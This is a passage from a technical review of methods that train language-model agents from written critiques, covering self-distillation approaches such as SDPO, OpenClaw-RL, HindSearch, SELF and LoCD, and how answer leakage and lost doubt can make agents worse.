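When Xi and colleagues removed the feedback during testing, the agents performed about as well as agents trained without language, and better in some environments. Misleading feedback reduced their performance to roughly the same level. The lasting benefit therefore appears to be much smaller than 20 points. Language improved efficiency most on moderately difficult tasks and had little effect on very easy or very hard ones. The result for easy tasks matches Lampinen and colleagues' finding that agents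 don't need explanations for features they would notice anyway.

### What separates the successes from the failures

*Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit when an agent explained its actions to a learner in a small, symbolic decision problem. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they didn't refer to the abstract structure of the task, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that the problem was simple, since Lampinen and colleagues' own agents gained nothing from explanations on easy puzzles.

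Across these experiments, reasons helped when they clarified something that the verdict left open. Lampinen and colleagues' agents saw three features that always coincided, so rewards alone, however many, could not have shown which one was meant. In trip planning, a rejected itinerary could have broken any of several constraints. But the critic of Zhong and colleagues had a separate label for every step and thousands of examples, so the reasons had little to add. By the same logic, "both candles belong in the drawer" helps an agent most when it knows only that its attempt failed, and least when it already has a reliable verdict on each of its thirty steps.

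The reasons also have to be true of what happened. Sentences about other rooms didn't help Lampinen and colleagues' agents, and unverified explanations nearly halved the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' shopping agent. The harm probably differed because the agents used the text differently. An agent can predict irrelevant sentences as a side output without much effect on its choices, but a language-model agent that writes a false reason before each action bases the action on that reason.

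Finally, a reason can only improve the agent if it is used in the agent's training. This is why the unchanged accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' critic doesn't contradict the large effects in the odd-one-out puzzle. In Zhong and colleagues' work, the reasons went to a person who inspected the data, whereas in the puzzle they shaped the memory from which the agent acted.

The size of the effect for current language-model agents is uncertain. The cleanest comparison of verdicts with and without reasons used small agents that had no language ability and chose among four objects. For language models, the best estimate is the advantage of 2 to 5 points over preference training, and unstable training may account for some of it. In household tasks, predicting the results of wrong actions worked just as well and doesn't require anyone to write a correct explanation.

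## How can a written critique correct individual words and actions?

A person or a capable language model can read the critique "the candles belong in the drawer" alongside the full record of the attempt and find the mistake at step 19, even though the critique doesn't mention that step. In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses this ability to give the agent a separate training signal for every word it wrote.

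### Scoring the same attempt twice

SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task several times without any critique.
2. The environment or a judge returns a text about each attempt, such as an error message.
3. The training program adds this text to the model's input. With the longer input, the model acts as the self-teacher. It doesn't write a new attempt, but recalculates how probable each word of the old one is now that the text is in view.
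4. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. The agent's own input still contains only the task, so it has to learn to do without the critique.

Let $x$ be the task, $f$ the feedback, and $y_{<t}$ everything the agent wrote before word $t$. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be pieces of words.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

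KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The "stopgrad" holds the self-teacher fixed during the update. Without it, training could reduce the divergence the wrong way, by making the self-teacher's predictions independent of the critique.

Reducing this loss is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual advantage. For any word $v$ that could come next, the advantage is

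$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It is positive if the critique makes the word more probable, negative if it makes the word less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Here are some illustrative values for the word at step 19 that says where candle 2 goes:

| Next word | Agent's probability | Self-teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
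| "shelf" | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| "drawer" | 0.15 | 0.75 | +1.61 |
| Any other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The agent learns to write "shelf" less often and learns which word should replace it. At step 18, where it took the candle out of the cabinet, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and the advantages are about 0. GRPO would give every word of this attempt the same advantage, which would be 0 if the whole group had failed. SDPO's advantages don't depend on whether any attempt succeeded, as long as there is a critique.

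The self-teacher scores each word given what the agent had already done. At step 20, candle 2 is on the shelf, so the self-teacher would probably score fetching it higher than opening another cabinet. This means the agent can also learn to recover from its mistake.

Hübotter and colleagues show a real case with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model scores its answer again after the feedback, the probabilities fall at the few places that make the range include n and barely change elsewhere, although the model has not seen any corrected code.

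Computing these advantages adds little time, because scoring an existing text is much faster than writing a new one. But they are not credit as Zhang defined it, which is the difference in outcome between two actions, because the method never resets the house to try the drawer instead. The advantages show only how the critique changes the model's predictions, and the loss includes no reward that could correct a misleading critique.

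### What SDPO achieved

The main test used 131 programming-contest questions from LiveCodeBench v6. When a program failed, the feedback contained the error message or the failed test. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score. The feedback came from a random half of the tests used for scoring. The results therefore seem to measure progress on these questions more than skill at new ones, though this applies to both methods.

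Some of the improvement comes from correct solutions rather than error messages. If any attempt in a group succeeds, SDPO also shows the self-teacher that solution. After 60 training steps, agents reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with their own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone therefore did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after somewhat longer training.

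Hübotter and colleagues also tested how much the text helps without word-by-word correction. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every word got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO. A separate value for the single most probable word at each position worked better, and values for the 100 most probable words at each position worked best. So the text helps even when it is reduced to one number per attempt, and keeping the detail helps further.

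SDPO depends on the model's ability to use a critique. It outperformed GRPO by a large margin with Qwen3-8B, but only slightly with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. With an older model of 1.5 billion parameters, it did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly reduced the largest model's performance.

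The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it was always an exact copy of the current agent, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A self-teacher frozen at the start of training gave 48.8%, and one that changed more slowly than the agent gave up to 50.6%. The agent became more accurate than the original self-teacher had been when it could see the feedback, so the starting model's ability to use feedback did not limit the agent's final accuracy.

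SDPO can also work without written feedback, by using a successful attempt to criticise the failed ones. On science questions and a tool-use task, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The tool-use task, where the model had to turn a request into the right software call, is the closest of these to what an agent does. On that task, SDPO scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO with one model and 2.9 points lower with the other.

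### Learning from the second attempt

Unlike SDPO, in which the self-teacher never redoes the task, Song and colleagues' method has the agent make a second attempt and trains it to produce that better attempt on its first try. In the candle task, the agent fails, reads "the candles belong in the drawer", and tries again. If it succeeds, training makes the second attempt more probable in response to the instruction alone.

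The update is proportional to

$$\left(R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the original task, $y_1$ is the second attempt, $R(y_1)$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the group's first attempts. The choice of average matters. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed, and all eight second attempts do. Measured against the first attempts, every second attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Measured against each other, as in GRPO, they would all get 0, and the agent would learn nothing from a critique that had worked perfectly.

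The agent wrote $y_1$ with the critique in view, so these attempts are not a fair sample of what it would do without one. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the attempt's probability without the critique to its probability with it. That ratio is a product over all the words, so if the critique raised each word's probability by 1%, the ratio for a 500-word attempt would be about 0.007. These ratios vary wildly between attempts and made training unstable, so Song and colleagues leave them out of the formula and accept some bias.

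Their other method trains the agent to predict the critic's words from the task and its own attempt, and adds this prediction loss to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' extra output for explanations, except that this agent can already read. The argument for it is that an agent with success rate $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to get a reliable direction from rewards, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique.

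The table shows scores on the first attempt, without any critique, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts | Learning from the second attempt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
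| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the training and test problems differ more. Practice with feedback generally does little for first attempts, except on Binary Matrix, where two-attempt GRPO reached 95%.

A control replaced the critic's text with a sentence stating only whether the agent's answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked less well on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. This is some of the best evidence that language models learn more from explanations than from being told only whether they are right. However, the critic had 235 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the agent, so its critiques could contain knowledge the agent lacked. The main comparison did not include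 an agent trained only to imitate the larger model's answers.

Neither Song and colleagues nor Hübotter and colleagues compare the two full methods. Hübotter and colleagues did test a simpler method, similar to the second-attempt method, that imitates the self-teacher's correct answers. It reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, 6.1 points below SDPO, even though it needed twice as much generated text.

### Learning from the user's next message

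An agent in use receives feedback after almost every action, which can be the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains on this feedback while people continue to use the agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's computer.

A judge reads each action together with what happened next and scores the action +1 if it seems to have worked, −1 if it didn't, and 0 if this is unclear. A request to redo something counts as −1. If the response to the action contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, "No, I meant the drawer" leads to a score of −1 and might become the hint "Put both candles in the drawer, not on the shelf," while "Thanks" leads to a score but no hint.

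The loss for each word $i$ combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_{\text{score}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{score}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}}$$

In the experiments both weights are 1. The score term pushes all the words of an action in the same direction. A user makes each request only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare, and the score itself serves as the advantage. The hint term works much like SDPO, in that the same model scores the action again with the hint in its input.

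A bad hint can change the probabilities of many words that were fine. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the program picks the one that keeps the self-teacher closest to the agent:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_i \left| S_i \cap S_{i,h} \right|$$

Here $S_i$ contains the agent's four most probable words at position $i$, and $S_{i,h}$ contains the self-teacher's four given hint $h$. In the candle example, "shelf" and "drawer" would be in both sets, because the hint only reverses their order. A vague hint such as "rethink your whole approach" might bring in different words throughout the attempt and score lower. The program also limits each log-probability difference to the range −1 to 1, so "shelf" would count as −1 instead of −1.39.

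By this criterion alone, a hint that changes nothing would get a perfect score. The judge has to screen out such hints earlier, when it decides whether there is anything to correct. Selecting hints helped in a test with a 32-billion-parameter agent. The agent took 12.5 sessions to learn users' preferences with selected hints, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, and 15.8 with scores alone.

A language model simulated the users in these tests. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used the agent to solve, grade and comment on school mathematics problems. The student disliked answers that looked machine-written, with bold text or numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the table gives the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply met a user's preferences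 three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 (stores notes, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints clearly beat using either alone. For an agent with a single user, though, it was no faster than keeping notes about the user's wishes, which doesn't change the model's weights but takes up space in the agent's input every time.

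The shared agent needed fewer sessions when the program considered more words at each position. It needed 10.3 sessions with the four most probable words, 20.2 with the top two, and 31.0 with only the word it had written. If the program considers only the written word, the agent can learn that "shelf" was wrong but isn't directly taught to write "drawer".

All three preferences concern style, and simple rules could check them, such as a minimum length of 100 tokens for the grading. Wang and colleagues also trained agents to use command lines, graphical programs, code repositories and tools, but those experiments used rewards without hints. Adding a score for each step to the final reward raised accuracy from 19% to 25% for tool use and from 31% to 33% for graphical programs. They tested hints on mathematics problems, with and without a tool, and the agents with hints learned more than the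 agents with rewards alone. They did not test whether hints help an agent with a long sequence of physical or on-screen actions. They acknowledge that, during live training, a malicious user could teach the agent bad behaviour with false corrections.

### A critic that knows the answer

A judge watching an agent work often doesn't know the right answer either, but the developers may have it during training. In *HindSearch*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the right answer to criticise agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia.

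In one example, the agent has to name the director of the 1985 film *Brazil*. It searches for "director of Brazil", finds pages about the country, and answers with the name of a Brazilian director. A judge receives the failed attempt and the correct answer, and writes at most 50 words about what the agent should have done. The judge explains that the agent confused the film with the country, and suggests adding "1985 film" to the query. It also suggests a query that contains the correct director's name, which leaks the answer.

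The training program puts the critique in front of every search in the attempt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the search words again. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{t \in M} \text{clamp}\left(\ell_t^{T} - \ell_t^{A},\, 0,\, 1\right) \ell_t^{A}$$

where $M$ contains the words of the searches in failed attempts, and $\ell_t^T$ and $\ell_t^A$ are the log-probabilities of word $t$ for the self-teacher and the agent. The clamp turns negative differences into 0 and caps positive ones at 1. The program adds this loss, with a weight of 0.01, to ordinary GRPO.

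Unlike SDPO's formula, this one covers only words the agent wrote and can only make them more probable. In the candle attempt, "shelf" would get 0 instead of −1.39, and "drawer" would get no value because the agent didn't write it. The critique therefore protects the good parts of a failed attempt, while GRPO's penalty for the whole attempt discourages the rest. A search for "Brazil 1985" would get some support even if the attempt ended in a wrong answer.

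Across seven question sets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with critiques gave exactly the right answer 39.4% of the time on average. The best earlier method, which trained the same model with GRPO and no critiques, reached 33.6%. The gain was almost identical on the two sets used in training and the other five, so the agent seems to have learned to search better, not just memorised leaked answers.

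| Version | Average exact answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO without critiques | 33.6% |
| Judge doesn't see the correct answer | 34.7% |
| Critique applied only to the first critical search | 35.5% |
| OpenClaw-RL's loss | 32.7% |
| Full method | 39.4% |

Most of the benefit disappears if the judge doesn't have the answer. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters instead of 27 billion also lowered the average, to 34.8%. Judging household tasks is easier in this respect because the instruction already states where the candles belong, but the judge may not have information about what is inside a closed drawer.

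The low result with OpenClaw-RL's loss comes from a reimplementation, tested on a kind of task the method wasn't designed for. When Liu and colleagues merged the scores and hints into a single advantage, as an earlier version of the method does, training collapsed within 85 steps. The signals from the outcome and the critique often had opposite signs for the same word, as they would for the correct step 18 of a failed candle attempt.

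These methods start the teacher and the agent as the same model so that differences between their predictions come mainly from the critique. When a stronger 7-billion-parameter model replaced the frozen 3-billion-parameter copy of the agent as teacher, training collapsed within 79 steps. The larger model assigned different probabilities to ordinary search words regardless of the critique, so the agent was learning to copy the larger model's word choices.

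### When the environment only reports what happened

Critics who know the answer are rare outside training exercises, but tools and programs always return some output. After step 19, the household simulator would return a message confirming that candle 2 is on the shelf. The message is true but contains no criticism, so to learn from it, the self-teacher has to infer that the result conflicts with the instruction.

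Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, found that small models do this poorly. Their method from October 2026, SELF, therefore adds a second exercise. Besides learning from a self-teacher that has seen the environment's response, the agent learns to predict that response from its own action. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-teacher}}$$

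and it uses no rewards, success labels or larger models. In the candle task, the agent would learn to expect "candle 2 is on the shelf" after the command that puts it there, and the self-teacher would use the same sentence to score the command again.

The tests used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark where the agent talks to simulated shoppers and uses a shop's software, and AppWorld, where it writes code to operate several applications. A τ-bench task counts as a success if at least one of four attempts succeeds, so those figures are higher than the success rate a customer would see with one attempt.

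| Training | Uses task rewards | τ-bench, 4-billion model | τ-bench, 8-billion model | AppWorld, 4-billion model | AppWorld, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 27.2% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO | No | 30.4% | 36.8% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | 33.3% | 39.1% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| SELF | No | 38.7% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 35.7% |

SDPO, which had beaten GRPO on programming questions, gained only 1 to 4 points here and fell behind GRPO. The feedback text is probably part of the reason, since a shop's database only returns an order, whereas a failed test in a programming contest identifies an error. When SDPO also received correct answers and success labels, it did even worse, scoring below the untrained model.

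Guo and colleagues measured the self-teacher's own success rate. At each step, the agent tried an action, the program recorded the response and restored the earlier state, and the self-teacher then chose its own action after seeing that response. Without the prediction exercise, the self-teacher succeeded on 30.1% of τ-bench tasks and the agent it was teaching on 29.4%. The self-teacher gained almost nothing from the feedback, so it had almost nothing to teach the agent. With the exercise, the self-teacher succeeded on 46.7% of tasks and the agent on 38.7%.

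Training agents only to predict responses lowered their score to 20.1%, from 27.2% for the untrained agent. They also predicted less well than agents trained with the full method, with a judge model accepting 37% of their predictions compared with 73%. Zhang and colleagues had found that predicting results helps household agents, but their agents then imitated an expert, whose role the self-teacher fills in SELF.

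### When the agent never does the right thing

Methods that score the agent's old attempts are weak at teaching actions the agent rarely takes. SDPO's loss multiplies each word's advantage by the agent's probability for that word. In the candle example, a probability of 0.15 for "drawer" gives a weighted advantage of 0.15 × 1.61 = 0.24. If the probability is only 0.001, the advantage rises to 6.6, but the weighted value falls to 0.007. The self-teacher also can't show what should come after "drawer", because the old attempt continues from the shelf.

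In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to train a model using a self-teacher that had been given useful advice. The self-teacher either scored the model's own attempts or wrote new ones for the model to imitate. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often the model solved them in 128 attempts. Scoring worked better than imitation on problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had never solved, scoring barely helped, while imitation helped a lot. In another test, models had to learn invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. Imitation taught all the answers quickly, but models learning from their own attempts took longer to learn longer answers, apparently because they had to get the beginning right before they could learn what came next.

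This seems to conflict with one of Hübotter and colleagues' results. They applied SDPO to nine programming questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training on one question at a time while the model kept trying. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts without training. But finding one solution in thousands of attempts is much easier than solving a problem reliably. The test also left out questions that no method solved, and repeated attempts alone often succeeded, so the model could already produce the right behaviour, though rarely.

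Localized Context Distillation (LoCD), the remedy in the October 2026 paper, combines the two approaches. The model finds the part of its attempt that went wrong and writes a short piece of advice about it. It then uses that advice to rewrite only the faulty part, starting from the situation the agent had reached. The agent then trains on the rewritten part. In the candle attempt, steps 1 to 18 would stay the same, and step 19 would become "put candle 2 in drawer 1".

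This is also one of the few tests of critique-based self-teaching on household tasks. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

| Training | All tasks | Two-object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Imitating fully revised attempts | 18.4% | 9.8% |
| Scoring the agent's own attempts | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| Scoring them only from the first error onwards | 25.6% | 13.7% |
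| LoCD | 33.1% | 15.7% |

LoCD was 7.5 points better than the next best method over all tasks. On two-object tasks, like the candle task, the percentages are consistent with 17 tasks and three attempts at each, which would mean LoCD succeeded in 8 of 51 attempts, against 7 for the scoring methods. Hao and colleagues don't compare LoCD with GRPO. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO agent of similar size completed 64.7% of two-object tasks, but it used a different model, a different training budget and the simulator's true reward.

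## What must a critique contain, and why does it sometimes make the agent worse?

A critique of the candle attempt could be one sentence about step 19 or a full demonstration that takes a different route around the kitchen. Either would help the self-teacher solve the task. But self-distillation adjusts the probability of every word the agent wrote, so the form of the critique also affects steps unrelated to the mistake.

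### Critiques that follow the agent's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested how the form of feedback affects training on mathematics problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions in numbered steps and was trained in one of three ways. The first was GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. In the second, the self-teacher's input included a correct solution from the dataset, and in the third, it included feedback from a frozen 32-billion-parameter critic. The critic was also given the correct solution, but was instructed to copy the model's correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step, and finish the solution in the model's own style.

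| Training signal | Correct answers, average over 12 attempts | Problems where the majority answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Correct solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Critique aligned with the model's steps | 35.8% | 56.7% |

On average accuracy, aligned critiques beat the correct solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11.

Kara and Ersoy explain the result by the advantage of each word. A correct solution from elsewhere uses different notation and phrasing, so a self-teacher given that solution lowers the probability of almost every word in the model's attempt, even if the whole attempt is correct. Training then penalises differences in style along with mistakes. With an aligned critique, the correct steps got positive advantages, and the negative advantages clustered just after the error.

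In the candle attempt, the agent fetched the candle on the countertop first. A demonstration that starts at the cabinet would count against the agent's first nine steps, even though they were correct. An aligned critique would repeat steps 1 to 18 and continue with "put candle 2 in drawer 1".

The steps that the critic copies from an attempt affect the advantages. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", the self-teacher drifted towards other phrasings and the correct step got negative advantages. When the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher tended to repeat the wrong step, so the mistake got a positive advantage. Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to continue a repeated passage the way it went the first time. Their evidence for these patterns is a handful of plotted attempts.

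The accuracy figures are also less reliable than they look. The test had 30 problems with 12 answers each, so the 5.27 points are the difference between 129 and 110 correct answers. The scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on those same problems. The self-teacher also ran in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which normally makes the model reason at length before it answers, while the model it taught did not. Later controls showed that this difference alone can improve a model, so it may account for some of the gap to GRPO. It can't explain the advantage over the correct solution, because both versions used the same pairing.

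### Critiques that give away the answer

Even an aligned critique of a failed attempt contains the final answer, which the agent won't have when it is deployed. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that after training with a self-teacher that had the correct solutions, their model sometimes cited a solution it hadn't been given. In one answer, when its input contained only the question, it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". These references, which they call leakage, became more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked after 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

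A variant of the candle task shows how this can happen. Suppose the kitchen has an upper and a lower drawer that look identical from outside. The owner keeps candles in only one of them, and the agent can find out which by looking inside both. The candles are in the upper drawer in half of the training kitchens and in the lower drawer in the other half. The critique always names the correct drawer. The table gives illustrative probabilities for the agent's next move.

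| Next move | Agent before training | Self-teacher, critique names upper drawer | Self-teacher, critique names lower drawer | Average of the two self-teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the upper drawer | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Use the lower drawer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Look inside both first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The agent doesn't see the critique, so it can't match both versions of the self-teacher. Yang and colleagues prove that the best it can do is to match their average. They split the loss into two parts:

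$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the agent's distance from that average. The second term, the mutual information, measures how strongly the hidden text $R$ affects the self-teacher's next word $Y_t$, given the task $X$ and everything written so far. In the example, training can reduce $\mathcal{L}^*$ to zero, but the second term stays at 0.43 whatever the agent does.

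The average is a bad target for this agent, although Yang and colleagues call it ideal. Suppose that looking first always leads to success and guessing works half the time. The agent succeeded 80% of the time before training and would succeed 55% of the time if it matched the average. (SDPO measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so it reaches a slightly different compromise, with about 60% success.) The critique names the right drawer, so the self-teacher doesn't need to look inside the drawers. The agent therefore learns to skip looking, which would have given it the same information.

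The part of the loss that training can't remove also makes the agent worse. Each example pushes the agent towards one particular drawer, and the agent can fit those examples by memorising accidental clues, such as a blue kettle that was in several kitchens where the upper drawer was correct. According to Yang and colleagues, the useful part of the signal dominates early in training and the accidental part later, which fits the early peak in accuracy.

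The critique "Look inside both drawers before you choose" would avoid the problem in this example because it is good advice in every kitchen. If it made the agent look first 90% of the time, the agent would succeed 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to let the reward decide whether a word becomes more or less likely, and to use the self-teacher only to decide by how much:

$$\hat{A}_t = A \cdot \text{clip}\left(\left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right)$$

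$A$ is the attempt's GRPO advantage, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the self-teacher and the agent give to the word. In the original candle attempt, $A$ was −0.58, and the agent gave "shelf" a probability of 0.80, while the self-teacher gave it 0.20. The ratio of 4 is capped at 1.2, so "shelf" gets −0.70, while words to which both give the same probability keep −0.58. In practice, the program mixes this value with the ordinary advantage and phases it out over the first 50 training steps.

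On five tests of visual reasoning, the method averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for self-distillation from full solutions. The self-distillation run used a learning rate ten times as high, so leakage may not be the only reason it did worse. The remedy also gives up one of the main attractions of critiques, because if every attempt in a group fails, $A$ is zero and the agent learns nothing, however good the critique is.

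### Losing doubt and alternatives

A model that can see the answer also expresses less doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues measured this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 100 mathematics problems. They varied the help in the model's input and counted how often the model used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

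| Help in the input | Correct answers | Length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop comes from shorter answers, but the rate of doubt words also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 5.

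Kim and colleagues then trained the model to imitate either 800 correct unaided answers (the first row) or 800 correct guided answers (the last row). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 54.8% before this training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. SDPO with full solutions lowered the AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test whether the doubt itself mattered, they ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under SDPO.

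SDPO had done well on programming and science questions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of tasks. The programming test reused its training questions, and the chemistry questions came in only six main types. SDPO also learned quickly when trained on up to 128 mathematics problems. With 512, it fell behind GRPO on the training problems. On new problems, it stayed below the untrained model even when trained on the full set of 14,000. By this reasoning, hesitating less might do little harm to a household agent that always works in one kitchen but a lot to one that has to cope with unfamiliar homes.

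In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues examined whether models also lose alternative lines of thought. They trained five models that reason at length, with worked solutions in the self-teacher's input. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five, from 61.2% to 60.4% in the mildest case and from 37.2% to 30.8% in the worst, a relative drop of 17%. In a control, the smallest model's score rose to 39.2% when a larger model taught it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same larger model was given the solution. So the harm came from the solution, not from this kind of training in general. It appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did about as well as before or better.

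Kaur and colleagues measured alternatives by counting "forks", positions where even the most probable next word has a probability below 25%. The median share of forks dropped from 8.3% to 3.5% when the full solution was provided. Words that open a new line of thought also lost credit. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave a "but" a log-probability 12.7 lower than the student did.

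These measurements don't establish that lost forks caused the lower scores, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge. The models' use of backtracking words barely changed after training, from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. In September, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, removed such words from the loss so that training no longer penalised them directly. The models used them about as often as before, and accuracy didn't improve. However, they tested this only where self-distillation was already helping, so protecting these words might still help where training does harm.

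### Does the self-teacher recognise the mistake?

Self-distillation assumes that a better-informed self-teacher will give wrong actions a lower probability. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this assumption for worked solutions in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The solution helped the self-teacher solve problems. On problems that the largest model had failed in all 12 attempts, its success rate rose from 0% to 58.6%. When it had to continue an attempt that broke off just after a mistake, it recovered 88.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% without the solution. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether the work so far was correct, the three models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained a mistake. In the household example, such a self-teacher would go on to put both candles in the drawer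 but not flag the mistake at step 19.

The probabilities were no better at picking out mistakes. Adding the solution moved the self-teacher's predictions further from the agent's in all 12 settings, but the gap was hardly greater for wrong attempts than for correct ones. In another test, the agent wrote four possible continuations from a point just before a mistake. Qiu and Agarwal compared the continuation the agent found most probable with the one the informed self-teacher favoured most relative to the agent. With the smallest model, the self-teacher's choice led to success 5.7 points more often. With the two larger models, the differences were +0.7 and −1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

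Some of the benefit of self-distillation doesn't come from the extra text. When the self-teacher ran in thinking mode and the agent didn't, removing the solution improved the trained agents, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the largest. In a milder case, Zhang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model gained 1.8 points with no solution and 3.1 with a polished one, a difference that isn't statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of text they compared. The content still mattered somewhat, because swapping in a solution to a different problem lowered performance by about two points. Attributing an improvement to critiques therefore requires a run with the same self-teacher and no critique, which Kara and Ersoy's comparison lacks.

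A text that names the wrong step might do better in these tests than a worked solution, which isn't a critique. The nearest evidence is a pilot by Qiu and Agarwal. GPT-5.6-Sol located the error in each failed attempt and wrote a repair instruction. The self-teacher turned this into a corrected continuation, and the agent trained to imitate it. The agent got better at predicting corrections for new problems, but it didn't recover from errors more often than an agent trained with standard self-distillation. The pilot tested one model on only 25 questions and the other on 20. The untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, which left little room for improvement.

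### Training the self-teacher as well

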